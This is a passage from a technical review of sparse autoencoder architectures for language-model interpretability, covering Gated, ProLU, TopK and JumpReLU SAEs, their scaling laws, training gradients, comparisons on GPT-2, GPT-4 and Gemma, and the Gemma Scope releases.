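$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x}\cdot x]} = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x} - x\|_2^2}$$

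The second form uses only quantities that researchers usually track during training. Suppose the mean squared length is 1 for the activations and 0.7 for the reconstructions, and the mean squared error is 0.2. Then γ is 1.4/1.5, or about 0.93, and making every reconstruction 7% longer would reduce the error. The first version of the preprint had an incorrect formula, which Marks spotted. That formula still gives the correct value when γ is 1, and the corrected plots showed the same pattern.

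Gated SAEs had a γ close to 1 on both GELU-1L and Pythia-2.8B, unlike plain SAEs. On Gemma-7B, a few badly trained SAEs of both kinds had a γ above 2, meaning their reconstructions were far too long, so a γ different from 1 does not always indicate shrinkage.

### Where the improvement comes from

A Gated SAE differs from a plain one in several ways at once, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed them one at a time on GELU-1L:

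- **Unfreezing the decoder:** when the auxiliary term could also change the decoder, the frontier got worse. This supports keeping the L1 penalty's influence away from the decoder columns.
- **Removing the rescaling parameter:** performance dropped slightly. The two paths could then differ only in their biases.
- **Untying the encoders:** separate matrices did slightly worse than shared directions, despite having many more parameters. The penalty's remaining influence on the shared directions therefore seems to do little harm.

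None of these changes separates the two most likely sources of the improvement, which are more accurate activation sizes and better directions. To separate them, the researchers trained plain SAEs of the same width as the Gated ones, froze them, and learned a new multiplier and shift for each latent's magnitude. The resulting "baseline + rescale & shift" model has the same form as a Gated SAE but keeps the plain SAE's encoder and decoder directions and its choice of active latents. The extra parameters removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the fidelity gap to the Gated SAE.

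This is the most informative experiment in the paper because it shows that the L1 penalty causes damage beyond shrinkage. Most of the improvement must come from differences in the parts that stayed frozen, and the researchers credited better encoder and decoder directions. A better firing threshold could also contribute, since the frozen SAE kept its original one. When they replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a stepwise search for the best latents, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best plain one. The encoder therefore probably accounts for more of the difference than the decoder does.

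The test covers only one site in a one-layer model, but Gao and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared ReLU and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small. They corrected active latents for shrinkage more thoroughly than one multiplier and shift per latent would, and this closed only part of the gap between the two methods.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised an objection to their own comparison. Plain SAEs tend to have many latents that fire very weakly, which raise L0 without improving the reconstruction much. Switching these off after training might easily close some of the gap between plain and Gated SAEs. Gao and colleagues found that a ReLU SAE trained with a low sparsity penalty and then thresholded sometimes did better than one trained to the same sparsity with a higher penalty, which gives the objection some support. The Gated SAE's advantage over a thresholded plain SAE is probably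 smaller than the published factor of two.

### The blinded rating study

Rajamanoharan and colleagues checked whether improving the frontier had made the latents harder to understand. They had people rate randomly chosen latents without knowing which kind of SAE each came from. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. Raters looked mainly at the text on which a latent fired most strongly, then answered "no" (scored 0), "maybe" (1) or "yes" (2) to whether it was interpretable. The researchers then paired Gated and plain latents that had the same rater, model, layer and site.

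Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test of whether they were more interpretable gave p = 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The separate intervals for Pythia (−0.07 to 0.33) and Gemma (−0.04 to 0.29) both include zero.

The study is good evidence that gating does not make latents much less interpretable, since even the lower end of the combined interval shows no loss, but it is too small to establish an improvement. Almost all of the difference came from MLP outputs, where Gated latents scored 0.40 higher (p = 0.003). Attention outputs and the residual stream showed practically no difference. The MLP result remains significant after correcting for testing three sites, but it came from one of several breakdowns of the same data and needs replication.

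Every rater was one of the paper's authors or a colleague of theirs. They were experienced with SAEs, but their judgements seemed to differ, so the ratings are partly subjective. The researchers acknowledged that the study does not show whether Gated latents are more useful for tasks such as steering a model or tracing its computations.

### ProLU, a parallel attempt

Two days before the Gated SAE reached the forum, Glen Taggart published a similar idea there. His activation function, in *ProLU* (2024), also separates the threshold from the strength. If m is the latent's pre-activation before any encoder bias and b is the bias, then

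$$\text{ProLU}(m, b) = \begin{cases} m & \text{if } m + b > 0 \text{ and } m > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A negative bias stops weak signals from activating a latent, as in a ReLU, but doesn't lower the output of a latent that fires. Taggart wanted this because a ReLU latent with a non-zero bias can give the correct output at only one signal strength, as in the toy example above.

The bias in ProLU gets no gradient, because it only affects whether the latent fires. The Gated SAE handles this problem with an auxiliary term, while Taggart used artificial gradients, in two versions. The first gives the bias a gradient of 1 whenever the latent is active. The second multiplies this gradient by the latent's strength. Taggart found the second version by experiment and later worked out that it follows from a straight-through estimator. Both versions beat plain SAEs on L0 and the language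 model's loss.

Taggart was unsure why. When he compared the SAEs in *ProLU* on the quantities in the training loss, squared error and the L1 norm, plain ReLU SAEs were on the frontier throughout. ProLU had an advantage only when he measured sparsity by L0. He suggested that the invented gradients might happen to push towards a lower L0, in which case his argument about strengths would not be the main explanation.

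The function turned out to be about ten years old. David Krueger commented that he and his co-authors had introduced it in an earlier paper on autoencoders, with one threshold for all units. Taggart added a separate threshold for each latent and a way of learning those thresholds.

In Gao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 small, ProLU had a worse trade-off than TopK, which was about level with Gated SAEs. One likely reason is that Taggart still applied the sparsity penalty to the latents' output values, which continued to push them down. Rajamanoharan and colleagues left ProLU out of their July 2024 experiments because of Gao and colleagues' result. However, the JumpReLU SAE they introduced there uses almost the same function, but with thresholds trained on an L0 penalty.

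## TopK autoencoders: fixing the number of active latents

Gated SAEs keep the L1 penalty but apply it only to the path that selects latents. In June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty. Their SAE keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed this design, the k-sparse autoencoder, in 2013.

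The encoder and the training loss are

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$$

The decoder is the same as in a plain SAE. The formula omits the encoder bias because it doesn't affect the final error. The OpenAI code also applies a ReLU in case one of the k largest pre-activations is negative, but this almost never happens.

TopK fixes the number of active latents at k, so training doesn't need an L0 penalty, which has no usable slope. For a given choice of k latents, the reconstruction error varies smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can adjust those latents. If one of them makes the reconstruction worse, its pre-activation falls until another latent replaces it in the top k. Latents outside the top k get no gradient from the reconstruction error on that token, and a latent that never reaches the top k gets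 none on any token. In tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. With a tied initialisation and AuxK, an auxiliary loss for dead latents, only 7% were dead even in the largest SAE.

### What TopK removes and what it imposes

Without an L1 penalty, nothing pulls the active latents towards zero. In the earlier four-latent example, a TopK SAE with k = 2 could therefore do as well as the Gated SAE.

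TopK also removes the need to search for a suitable λ. A researcher who wants an L0 of 50 sets k to 50, whereas with a penalty they have to guess λ, train the SAE and then measure its L0. For their comparisons, Gao and colleagues tried five values of λ for ReLU and Gated SAEs and six for ProLU, each at several learning rates. One version of ProLU had an L0 below 25 at every λ they tried. TopK SAEs also don't need unit-length decoder columns, which stop an SAE from lowering the L1 penalty by rescaling, but Gao and colleagues kept them because they slightly reduced the error.

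The drawback of TopK is that every token gets exactly k latents, however many features it contains. Suppose one token contains a single feature and another contains three, all orthogonal and with a strength of 1. An SAE with k = 2 has one more latent than it needs on the first token but must drop a feature on the second, which gives a squared error of 1. An SAE that could use one latent on the first token and three on the second would have the same average L0 and no error.

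GPT-2 small shows signs of this mismatch. Tokens later in the context were harder to reconstruct, and Gao and colleagues suspected that these tokens carry more features. The two latents that fired most often, on about 40% and 35% of tokens, both tracked a token's position in the context, and TopK probably prevented them from firing at lower values. The group thought that fixing the number of active latents per token was probably suboptimal and suggested constraining the average instead, which BatchTopK later did.

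### The comparison on GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, ProLU and Gated SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. In the MSE comparison mentioned earlier, which used SAEs with 32,768 latents, TopK beat ReLU and ProLU and was about level with Gated. TopK also did best on delta LM loss, which they compared at 131,072 latents.

TopK's advantage over ReLU also grew with dictionary size. At an L0 of 128, MSE fell faster for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs as the dictionary grew, so a test on small dictionaries would understate the difference.

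The gain was larger on delta LM loss than on MSE. Among SAEs with an L0 of 128 and the same MSE, the TopK ones raised the language model's loss less. Their errors must therefore be more concentrated in directions that have less effect on the model's predictions, but it isn't clear why. Runs on GPT-4 gave consistent results, although the group had less confidence in them.

Dead latents are unlikely to explain the gap, because the baselines generally had no more of them than the TopK SAEs. But the group was testing its own method, so a comparison by other researchers is useful. In July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU, their new method, consistently beat Gated but only matched or slightly beat TopK. This suggests TopK was at least as good as Gated on that model too.

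### Re-optimising the active latents

Gao and colleagues' refinement experiment also helps explain TopK's advantage. When they re-optimised the values of the active latents, they found shrinkage in ReLU SAEs, but in TopK SAEs the adjustments were smaller and had no consistent direction, as expected if TopK has no shrinkage.

Refinement noticeably lowered both the MSE and the language model's loss for both kinds of SAE. So even without shrinkage, a TopK encoder doesn't produce the best values. It computes each pre-activation from one dot product, but the best value for a latent depends on which overlapping latents are also active.

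TopK still performed better after both kinds of SAE were refined. Refinement gave each SAE the best activation values for its decoder and selected latents, so the remaining gap must come from which latents are selected or from the decoder directions.

### A scaling law for width and sparsity

Setting k directly made it easy to vary sparsity and width separately. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs to convergence on GPT-4 activations and fitted a formula to their normalized MSE (FVU). In this formula, n is the width of the SAE:

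$$L(n,k) = \exp(\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n) + \exp(\zeta + \eta \ln k)$$

The fitted coefficients are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term is the part of the error that a wider dictionary can reduce. The second is the irreducible loss, which depends only on k.

For k = 32 and n = 2¹⁷ (131,072 latents), ln k is 3.466 and ln n is 11.784. The first exponent is −0.500 + 0.901 − 0.200 − 1.715 = −1.514, which gives a reducible part of 0.220. The second is −1.320 − 0.295 = −1.615, which gives an irreducible part of 0.199. The predicted FVU is their sum, 0.419. The same calculation for other settings gives these values, with small discrepancies from rounding:

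| k | Width | Reducible part | Irreducible part | Predicted FVU |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 32 | 2¹⁷ | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 32 | 2²⁰ | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 64 | 2¹⁷ | 0.187 | 0.188 | 0.374 |
| 64 | 2²⁰ | 0.125 | 0.188 | 0.313 |

At k = 32, making the dictionary eight times as wide lowers the predicted FVU from about 0.42 to 0.36. Doubling k to 64 at the smaller width lowers it to about 0.37, as does quadrupling the width at k = 32.

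Because γ is negative, extra width helps more when more latents are active. The reducible part falls as n^−0.16 at k = 32 and as n^−0.19 at k = 64. Halving it at k = 32 would take a dictionary about 70 times as wide.

The law holds only when k is small compared with the number of entries in the activation. In GPT-2 small, where activations have 768 entries, the trends bent sharply at k = 512. At that k, the SAEs learned many latents that fired on a large share of tokens, much as principal component analysis describes every input with the same few directions.

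*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a similar experiment with transcoders, related networks that predict the output of MLP layers. FVU fell as the −0.16 power of width and the −0.13 power of k, so doubling width cut it by about 11% and doubling k by about 9%. The width exponent looks the same as the one for GPT-4 at k = 32, but it describes the whole FVU, while the GPT-4 exponent leaves out the irreducible part. The paper also notes that fixing L0 lets researchers isolate the effect of width, whereas widening JumpReLU dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty also changes their L0.

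### Why a lower error at a larger width can mislead

Comparisons of MSE across widths are unfair because a wider SAE can encode more information in its choice of active latents. Excluding the latents' values, the choice of 32 latents can carry about 426 bits when there are 2¹⁷ to choose from and about 522 bits when there are 2²⁰. An SAE could use the extra 96 bits to reduce its error even if the added latents matched nothing the language model itself uses.

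The same objection applies to a second fit by Gao and colleagues, for the lowest FVU at a given training budget:

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. The formula predicts an FVU of 0.31 with a ten-millionth of GPT-4's compute and 0.24 with a hundred-thousandth. The group called this approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs because they are trained to produce useful latents, and reconstruction is only a means to that.

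### The irreducible term

At k = 32, the irreducible term makes up nearly half of the predicted error for 2¹⁷ latents. Scaling laws for language models have a similar term because text is partly unpredictable. Gao and colleagues had expected no such term for SAEs, since a large enough dictionary could reconstruct any activation, but their formulas fitted much worse without one.

They suspected that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that width helps less with the unstructured ones. To test the extreme case, they trained TopK SAEs on 768-dimensional random noise. The error fell with width n as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 on GPT-2 small. At these rates, an eightfold increase in width removes 8% of the error on noise and 42% on GPT-2 small. Error that falls this slowly would look almost constant over the widths anyone has trained. If this explanation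 is right, the irreducible term is a convenient approximation and the error has no true floor.

Curvature is another possible cause. If activations lie on curved surfaces, sums of a few fixed directions may only approximate them. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 150 synthetic surfaces to separate the effects of dimension and curvature. The surface's dimension determined how quickly the error fell with SAE width, and its curvature determined how much error was left at the largest width.

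Zaher and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to 844 existing JumpReLU SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The benefit of extra width varied between layers, and the geometry of the activations predicted some of this variation. The GPT-4 coefficients come from one layer, so they may not apply to other models, or even to other layers of GPT-4. There is less evidence about floors, because most Gemma layers had SAEs of only two widths, which is too few to estimate a floor.

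A falling error might also be weak evidence that an SAE is learning new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines whether multidimensional features could make scaling pathological. For example, an SAE might use its extra latents to cover one curved surface more and more finely while still missing rarer features.

### The 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4

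Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They did not have enough compute to train it to convergence. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered, with zero ablation as the baseline.

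The two figures describe the same rise in loss. The percentage is high because it is measured against the much larger rise caused by zeroing the residual stream, as in the earlier Gemma-7B example. The compute figure looks much worse because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute increases, so even a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute.

The compute figure is also more informative for studying what GPT-4 can do that weaker models cannot, because much of that difference could be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. But calculating the figure requires knowing how loss depends on compute for comparable models, and few groups outside the large AI companies know this for their own models.

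### Overfitting to k

Gao and colleagues tested TopK SAEs with a different number of active latents, k′, from the k used in training. As k′ increased, the MSE improved up to k and slightly beyond it, then got much worse. The effect on the language model's loss was milder. They described this as a kind of overfitting to k. The latents ranked just below the top k usually have positive pre-activations, but the SAE was not trained to reconstruct with them included.

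Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds the reconstruction errors for two values of k:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

With k = 32, the loss is the error with 32 latents plus one eighth of the error with 128. This was enough for reconstruction to keep improving over the whole tested range of k′, but the error at k itself is slightly higher than with ordinary TopK training.

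The group also replaced TopK at test time with a fixed threshold, so that the number of active latents could differ between tokens. In ordinary TopK SAEs, the threshold gave the same MSE as TopK when the average L0 was below the training k, and a higher MSE when it was above k. With Multi-TopK, the two methods gave nearly the same MSE across the whole range of L0. Letting the number of active latents vary only at test time did not improve reconstruction, although it might help if the SAE were also trained that way.

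### Are TopK latents easier to interpret?

Gao and colleagues used the automatic method Neuron to Graph to describe each latent by the token patterns that activate it. On GPT-2 small, recall (the share of a latent's activations that these patterns predicted) was over 1.5 times as high for TopK latents as for ReLU latents at similar L0, and precision was only slightly lower. TopK latents therefore seem to have fewer stray activations. The method can capture only very simple patterns, so this result is only weak evidence about latents for more abstract concepts.

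In the same month, Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly compared TopK and Gated SAEs with standard ones in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates June 2024* (2024), a collection of results that the company called preliminary. According to Rajamanoharan and colleagues, Cunningham and Conerly found TopK and Gated latents similarly interpretable. But the TopK SAEs tended to have more latents that fire very often, and these were harder to interpret when L0 was high.

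Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found more of these latents in TopK than in Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. Latents active on over 10% of tokens made up less than 0.06% of each SAE's latents, or at most 78 of about 131,000. They can still matter for L0, since 78 such latents would account for at least 7.8 of the active latents on an average token.

Newer methods could have better L0 figures simply because they optimise L0 more directly. Anthropic raised this concern in its August 2024 *Circuits Updates*, which tested six SAE variants on a medium-sized language model. The researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to predict which of two similar sentences would activate a latent, and which of two latents a given text would activate. The newer variants beat plain SAEs on these tests too, so their advantage was not limited to L0. The differences among the newer variants were too small for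 the tests to rank them reliably, and Anthropic suggested choosing between them on practical grounds such as ease of use.

### Llama Scope

Later in 2024, He, Shu and colleagues released *Llama Scope*, a public collection of 256 TopK SAEs for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. The collection covers the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of all 32 layers, plus a transcoder for each layer, at widths of about 32,000 and 128,000. Each SAE uses k = 50.

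On the residual stream at three layers, TopK SAEs had an L0 of around 50, compared with around 150 for plain SAEs, with equal or better explained variance and delta LM loss. He et al. attributed this to less shrinkage and to the removal of weakly firing latents. As with Gated SAEs, the advantage would probably be smaller if the plain SAEs were thresholded after training. GPT-4o rated 768 latents for how clear a pattern they followed, and gave TopK and plain SAEs similar scores.

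The group changed the standard TopK recipe in three ways:

- **Selection by contribution:** the SAE ranks each latent by its activation times the length of its decoder column, so the columns no longer need to have unit length.
- **A gradual start:** the number of active latents falls from 4,096 to 50 over the first 10% of training. With k fixed at 50 from the beginning, some latents did not fire until halfway through.
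- **A threshold after training:** a single cut-off replaces TopK, chosen so that 50 latents are active on average.

With the threshold, a latent can activate even when 50 others are stronger, so L0 can vary with the text. On documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, L0 rose to 55, and reconstruction error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data.

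## JumpReLU autoencoders: learning a threshold for each latent

The Llama Scope SAEs got their threshold after training, and all latents shared it. A few months earlier, in July 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published an SAE that learns a separate threshold for each latent during training. Its activation function is

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$$

where z is the latent's pre-activation, θ is its positive threshold and H is the step function. The output is z if z is above θ, and zero otherwise. The thresholds are the only parameters that a JumpReLU SAE adds to a plain one. A Gated SAE with shared directions computes the same function, so the main novelty was the training method.

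### Why a threshold helps

The pre-activations below are invented values for one latent on six tokens. The feature that the latent detects is present only on the last three tokens, where the pre-activation equals the feature's true strength.

| Pre-activation | Feature | ReLU | ReLU, bias lowered by 0.4 | JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.3 | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | absent | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
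| 0.4 | absent | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | present | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | present | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | present | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| **Tokens with the latent active** | | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total squared error** | | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0 |

As in the toy example for Gated SAEs, a ReLU produces either false positives or activations that are too low, and the threshold avoids both. In a real language model the two groups of pre-activations overlap, so any threshold lets through some false positives or misses some weak occurrences. But moving the threshold doesn't change the activations that remain above it, whereas moving a ReLU's bias changes all of them.

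### Training on L0 itself

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained the SAE on the quantity they wanted to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

Each active latent adds λ to the loss, whatever its strength. In the earlier single-latent example, with true strength a, keeping the latent adds λ and dropping it adds a² in squared error. The best threshold is therefore √λ, and a latent above it keeps its full strength. With λ = 0.4, the threshold is about 0.63. In the four-latent example, this would keep the latents with strengths 1 and 5 and leave a squared error of 0.10. An L1 penalty with λ = 1.0 kept the same two latents but left an error of 0.60.

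The difficulty is that θ appears in this loss only inside step functions, so its gradient on almost any single token is zero.

The encoder and decoder weights get no gradient from the L0 term either, but this does little harm, because the thresholds control sparsity and the weights are trained only to reconstruct the activation. TopK SAEs also train their weights only for reconstruction, but they control sparsity by keeping the k largest pre-activations.

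### The gradient of the expected loss

The average loss over many tokens does have a slope with respect to the threshold. Suppose that 1% of tokens have a pre-activation between 0.50 and 0.51. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 turns the latent off on those tokens. This lowers the sparsity penalty by λ on each of them and raises their squared error by an average of E, so the average loss over all tokens changes by 0.01 × (E − λ). A smaller rise would affect fewer tokens, so the average loss changes smoothly even though the loss on each token jumps.

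For an infinitely small rise, the exact slope is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_x[\mathcal{L}(x)]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[I_i(x)\,\big|\,\pi_i(x) = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

$$I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\,d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

- **p_i(θ_i)** is the probability density of the latent's pre-activations at the threshold. It measures how many tokens a small move would affect.
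- **The expectation of I_i** is the average increase in squared error from turning the latent off, taken over the tokens right at the threshold.
- **λ** is the saving from having one fewer active latent.

If firing the latent reduces the reconstruction error by more than λ, the slope is positive, and gradient descent lowers the threshold so that the latent fires more often. If firing reduces the error by less than λ, the threshold rises.

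The formula agrees with the single-latent case. A token exactly at the threshold counts as half active, so the remaining error x − x̂ is half of θd, and I equals θ². The slope is zero when θ² = λ, so the threshold is again √λ.

### Estimating the gradient from nearby tokens

A training batch will almost never contain a token exactly at the threshold, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues used tokens close to it. For a batch of N tokens, their estimate is

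$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I_i(x_\alpha) - \lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The function K is 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere, so only tokens whose pre-activations are within ε/2 of the threshold contribute. Statisticians call this method kernel density estimation and call ε the bandwidth.

Suppose a batch has 4,096 tokens, ε is 0.001 and λ is 0.0006. Three tokens fall inside the window, with I values of 0.0010, 0.0004 and 0.0001, so the differences from λ add up to −0.0003. Dividing by Nε, which is 4.096, gives a slope of about −0.00007, so the threshold rises slightly. The other 4,093 tokens do not affect this update.

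In practice, nobody has to code this sum. The researchers replaced the missing derivatives with two pseudo-derivatives, marked here with a tilde:

$$\frac{\tilde\partial}{\tilde\partial\theta}\,\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

$$\frac{\tilde\partial}{\tilde\partial\theta}\,H(z-\theta) = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{z-\theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

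When the threshold passes z, the latent's output drops by θ and the count of active latents drops by 1. The pseudo-derivatives spread each drop evenly over a window of width ε. They are used only in the backward pass, so the SAE's output keeps its sharp jump. Applying the chain rule with this straight-through estimator gives exactly the sum above. The substitute gradient therefore estimates the true gradient of the expected loss, which gives it a firmer basis than the gradients Taggart first found by experiment for ProLU.

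The choice of ε trades noise against bias in the estimate. Few tokens fall within a narrow window, so the estimate is noisy, while a wide window includes many tokens too far from the threshold to represent those at it, which biases the estimate. *Gemma Scope* reports that when ε was too small, the thresholds failed to train and the SAEs were not sparse. When ε was too large, the SAEs were sparse but reconstructed less well than they could have.

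A window width of 0.001 worked across models, layers and sites, provided that the activations had a mean squared length of 1. The shape of the kernel K made little difference. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a λ of 0.0006 gave an L0 of about 50. The single-latent formula would put the threshold for that λ at about 0.024, roughly 25 times the window width.

The same pseudo-derivatives work for other penalties on the number of active latents. One version replaces the L0 term with

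$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|f(x)\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

which lets a researcher choose L0 in advance, as with TopK. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the resulting SAEs came close to their targets and had about the same frontier as those trained with the ordinary L0 penalty.

### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU SAEs with Gated and TopK SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31, on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output. All the training curves had levelled off by the end of the 8 billion training tokens.

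At equal L0, JumpReLU consistently had a lower delta LM loss than Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK. Since JumpReLU and Gated SAEs compute the same function, their difference in loss must come from training. The L0 penalty seems to be the important part, because JumpReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were not clearly better than Gated ones.

Dead latents probably don't explain the gap. About 40% of the Gated SAEs' latents were dead at layer 20 with the original loss, but a modified loss that avoided this produced a similar frontier. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had few dead latents, and JumpReLU didn't need an auxiliary loss to prevent them.

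JumpReLU also takes less compute to train than either alternative, because it has no auxiliary term and does not have to find the largest pre-activations for every token. Taking this into account, the researchers called it "a mild improvement" over existing methods. They published results for only one language model, although their early experiments on Pythia looked similar.

Yin, Townsend and colleagues measured SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on Pythia-160m, which provides a rough independent check. A JumpReLU SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 155 had a delta LM loss of 0.116, compared with 0.125 for a TopK SAE of the same width with an L0 of 160. The TopK SAE had a slightly lower squared error. This is only one pair, but it is consistent with the two methods performing nearly equally well.

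Latents from all three methods were about equally interpretable. Five people rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs and gave each method similar ratings. In an automated test, Google's Gemini Flash wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to predict the latent's activations. The correlation between predicted and real activations differed only slightly between methods on average, and varied much more among latents from the same method. Latents from an untrained JumpReLU SAE did much worse, but still better than chance.

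### Latents that fire on many tokens

Like TopK SAEs, JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. These latents make up less than 0.06% of the dictionary and tend to be harder to interpret when L0 is high. But Gated SAEs sometimes have more latents that fire on over 1% of tokens than JumpReLU SAEs do.

Each time a latent fires, an L1 penalty grows with its activation strength, while an L0 penalty is fixed, so L0 penalizes latents that fire often and strongly less than L1 does. This may be why Gated SAEs have fewer of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggested that Gated SAEs might already be close to the best frontier attainable without very frequent latents. If so, removing these latents from a JumpReLU SAE would eliminate much of its advantage over Gated SAEs.

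The interpretability study was very unlikely to detect a problem with these latents, because a random sample of 405 would contain, on average, no more than about 0.24 of them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, later argued that averaging over randomly chosen latents can be misleading for this reason, and explored weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

There is good evidence that many of the frequent latents represent something real. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions that such latents span from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer frequent latents than the original. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. If frequent latents were only a by-product of training,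 the new SAE should have produced them again.

Many of these latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Latent activations cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. An earlier workshop version of the study, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random starting points recovered the same subspace but not the same individual latents. The subspace therefore seems to be a property of the language model, while its division into latents is partly arbitrary.

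Sun and colleagues also found roles for many of the frequent latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or document, which a language model could use on every token. One fires on about 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 output tokens it affects most begin with the letter R. Another helps control how uncertain the model's predictions are, and removing its direction changed that uncertainty much more than removing random directions did.

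The evidence is weaker for latents that seem to follow the current topic of a text. Steering Gemma with one of these latents often moved its output towards the topic that the latent had marked in one text, but the same latent marked unrelated topics in other texts.

### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, an open collection of JumpReLU SAEs, on 31 July 2024. It covers the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and the residual stream at three layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting each sparsity level separately, with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million latents. Each was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

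The team chose JumpReLU because its frontier was slightly better and because the number of active latents can differ between tokens. They used the same bandwidth and learning rate for every run, which is good evidence that the method needs little retuning. Even with L0 free to vary, reconstruction error on the residual stream at the middle layer of the 9B model was close to zero for the first few tokens of a text and kept rising with position. A cluster of latents that activate very often also remained at every width from 16,000 to 524,000.

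Google DeepMind (2025) announced the successor on 19 December 2025. According to McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, it covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including the versions tuned to follow instructions. It keeps the JumpReLU function, the straight-through estimator and the bandwidth of 0.001, but changes the loss:

- **A target for L0:** the penalty grows with the square of the distance from a chosen L0. The targets are 10 and 100 for SAEs at every layer, and 10, 50 and 150 at four selected layers.
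- **A frequency penalty:** an extra term acts on latents that fire too often. A latent's frequency is the batch average of its step function, so the same pseudo-derivative can train it.
- **Matryoshka training:** nested portions of the dictionary also have to reconstruct the activation.

With a strong frequency penalty, no latent in the residual stream SAEs fired on more than 10% of tokens. McDougall and colleagues did not compare the frontier with and without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty reduces fidelity, or whether Gated SAEs are, as suggested, near the limit for SAEs without these high-frequency latents.

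A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a post about this kind of penalty, had raised a more basic objection. If frequent latents represent features that really are active most of the time, splitting them into rarer ones could improve interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from what the language model computes. The experiment by Sun and colleagues strengthens this objection. An SAE under a frequency penalty must either leave these features out of its reconstruction or spread them over several latents.

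### Rational SAEs: learning the shape of the activation function

JumpReLU learns where each latent starts to fire, but the output above the threshold is always z itself. The Rational SAE, first published in June 2026, learns this part of the function too. Yin and colleagues use a rational function, which is one polynomial divided by another:

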